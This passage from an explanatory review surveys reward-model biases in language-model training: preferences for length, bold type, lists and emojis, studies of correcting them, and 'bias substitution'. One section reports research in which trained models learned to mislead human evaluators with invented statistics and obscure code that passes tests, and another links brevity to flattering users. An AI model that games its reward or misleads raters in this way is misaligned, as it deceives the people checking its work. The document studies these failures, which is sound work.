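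Any preference the judges had for long answers can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

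The original preferences favored longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the choices in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But on WebGPT, the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions never became confident for most of the training pairs. Where they did, the models usually gave the longer answer the higher score, even when raters had chosen the shorter one. Length may have been one of the few patterns simple enough for the models to learn.

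### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting is even easier to add than length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared 200 answers that had a given feature with answers that lacked it. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and two reward models from that period favored the answer with the feature.

| Judge or reward model | Bold type | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
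| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

In 2024, the reward models FsfairX and ArmoRM both strongly favored answers with bold type, but FsfairX usually favored answers without emojis, and ArmoRM usually favored those without links.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, leaving 71,600 pairs, then added a few in which the formatted answer always won.

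| Biased pairs added | Reward model favors bold type | Reward model favors lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The researchers added the bold pairs and the list pairs in separate tests. About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. However, the remaining data had no examples of a formatted answer losing, so 500 pairs would probably have less effect in ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose. The reward model slightly favored bold type even after the researchers had removed every example of it.

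The effect on the final answers depended on how developers used the reward model. One method is to have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. When the reward model was biased toward bold type and lists, increasing the number of candidate answers from one to 256 raised the share of selected answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

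Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Zhang and colleagues used a biased reward model to choose the pairs from the model's own answers. Formatting increased more when they did this in three rounds than in one round with the same total number of questions. Each later round started with a model that already used more formatting, so more of the answers available to the reward model were formatted.

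This happened without anyone trying to produce heavily formatted answers. A company can also pursue voters' preferences deliberately, as Meta did with the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered on Arena.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Longer and more formatted answers are not necessarily more misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes people accept more wrong answers. In one task, a small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

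| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

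The models' correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they did not seem to be trying less hard.

The trained models misled people in ways that length and layout do not explain. Their arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their invented evidence was more believable. For example, one model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals. Their programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so students relied more on running tests. Many wrong programs passed all the tests the students wrote.

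*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with this training. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could score an argument on how good it sounded but not on whether it was true. As a result, correct answers earned the model little extra reward.

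Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with complete passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy did not improve, but some other difference between the experiments must have contributed to the original decline.

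They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers in the corrected version would be more convincing. They also did not retrain the models for the other two rows of the table, although they found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues' experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth. Their control supports this reading: a model rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Ordinary training falls between these two cases, since raters can check some claims but not others.

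### Reward models that penalise length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some newer reward models have the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct, concise answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect answer averaging 184, and a correct but verbose answer averaging 477.

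A good reward model should favor both correct answers over the incorrect one. The table shows how often each model did so, and how often it favored the verbose answer after Fein and colleagues applied a correction inside the model.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
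| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa mostly chose the longer answer, so it looked good at recognising correct answers when they were verbose. When the answers were of similar length, it did no better than chance. The four newer models could recognise correct answers, but all did worse when the correct answer was verbose. AllenAI's model chose the incorrect answer over the verbose correct one 44% of the time.

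Marking down a padded answer is reasonable if the alternative is concise and also correct, but not if the alternative is incorrect. However, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the verbose versions and may have introduced mistakes or confusing steps, which could explain some of the penalty.

The test also included no verbose incorrect answers, so it can't show how often the newer models would prefer a verbose incorrect answer to a concise correct one. These models also don't penalise length everywhere. On a broader benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards correlated positively with length (0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). Longer answers on that benchmark may have been better, or the model's preference may depend on the type of question.

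### Balancing the data and separating the scores

Balancing the preference data before training the reward model can reduce length bias. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and automated judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time.

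Balancing did not work on the other two sets. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model had learned the same preference in other ways.

Another approach is to score different qualities separately. Before choosing between two answers, the raters in the Nvidia project rated each one for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training a reward model to predict all five ratings lets a developer give verbosity no weight. Separate scores are easier to understand, but not necessarily more accurate. Wang and colleagues' model scored 92.4 on RewardBench when trained on all five ratings and 93.0 when trained on helpfulness alone. ArmoRM also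 combines several scores. This may be why it had no preference for lists, but it favored bold type more than any other feature.

### Correcting the reward afterwards

Developers can also reduce the reward for every extra word. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, training failed to increase the reward. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred them to answers from a model trained without the penalty only 44% of the time.

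More recent corrections change the reward model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while reading an answer. For the correction in the table above, Fein and colleagues compared this activity for verbose and concise correct answers. They took the average difference as the direction that represents length, then removed the activity's component in that direction whenever the model scored an answer. This brought the results for verbose answers closer to those for concise ones in all five models. In a test of choosing the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem, the correction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

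Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, corrected for several features at once. They found the reward model's internal units, or neurons, whose activity rose or fell with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or words shared with the question. When the model scored an answer, they replaced the activity of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with a typical value.

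Their example is a question about why leaves change color in autumn. The reward model FsfairX scored a long answer with bold type and a made-up "autumn hormone" slightly above a short correct one. The correction reversed the order. But the original gap was only 0.016, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 50.4% chance of preferring the wrong answer. In this example, FsfairX failed to distinguish the answers rather than strongly favoring the wrong one.

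Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to train other models, and compared the results with those from two simpler methods. One subtracted a fixed penalty for each character. The other used a regression to estimate how much of the reward came from length, then subtracted that amount. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B with rewards from FsfairX. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

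| Reward used in training | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,968 | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| Uncorrected | 2,368 | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Regression | 1,929 | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Changed neurons | 2,345 | 51.2% | 39.5% |

Changing the neurons gave the highest ordinary win rate but left the answers almost as long as before. The length penalty shortened them by about a fifth and gave the highest length-controlled win rate, as it did in all four combinations of model and reward model that the researchers tried. The best remedy therefore depends on whether the extra text was useful, which neither win rate measures.

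The regression can also overcorrect. Shinoda and colleagues tested FsfairX on pairs in which the better answer was either more or less elaborately written than the worse one. Before the correction, its accuracy was 88% when the better answer was more elaborate and 50% when it was plainer. Afterwards, the figures were 60% and 80%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the regression had mostly replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias toward plain ones.

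### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can lead training to exploit another, which they call bias substitution. For example, a model that can no longer gain reward by writing more may gain it by sounding more certain, since reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

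Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

| Measure | Lowest penalty (0) | Highest penalty (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

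The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate on trivia questions and more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. These problems did not appear in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused them.

It is less certain that sounding more confident made the model less accurate. Shorter answers may have left it less room to work out or correct an answer. The penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens was also severe. In Fein and colleagues' tests of one reward model from the same Skywork family, good and bad answers differed by an average of 3.65 points, so the penalty can easily outweigh a difference in quality. A gentler penalty might do less harm.

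Length is also related to whether a response sides with the user. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so rewarding brevity could also encourage flattery. But in the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to the user.

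Ordinary tests of reward models can miss this problem because they use a fixed set of answers, while training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even a test that uses the true quality of every answer in a fixed set can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, four cases have the same reward model, correction and test results, but training succeeds in some and fails in others because the starting models differ.

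Across five reward models, the regression correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to many questions. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models favored shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The second result matters more because training compares answers to the same question.

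Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or using that reward to choose among a model's answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

### What developers ask models to do

After training, developers can also ask for shorter or plainer answers. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 and its prompting guide both include such wording.

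These documents state how the company wants its models to behave, but do not measure how often they do. The guide's only remark about actual behavior is that Claude Fable 5.1 formats less than earlier models. It gives no figures for this, and the remark is not about correctness.

Developers need to test correctness separately from length, because a length penalty in training and an instruction to be brief can both lower accuracy. When Le Jeune and colleagues instructed models to be brief, most of them became worse at resisting misinformation, and a developer who only counted words would have missed this.
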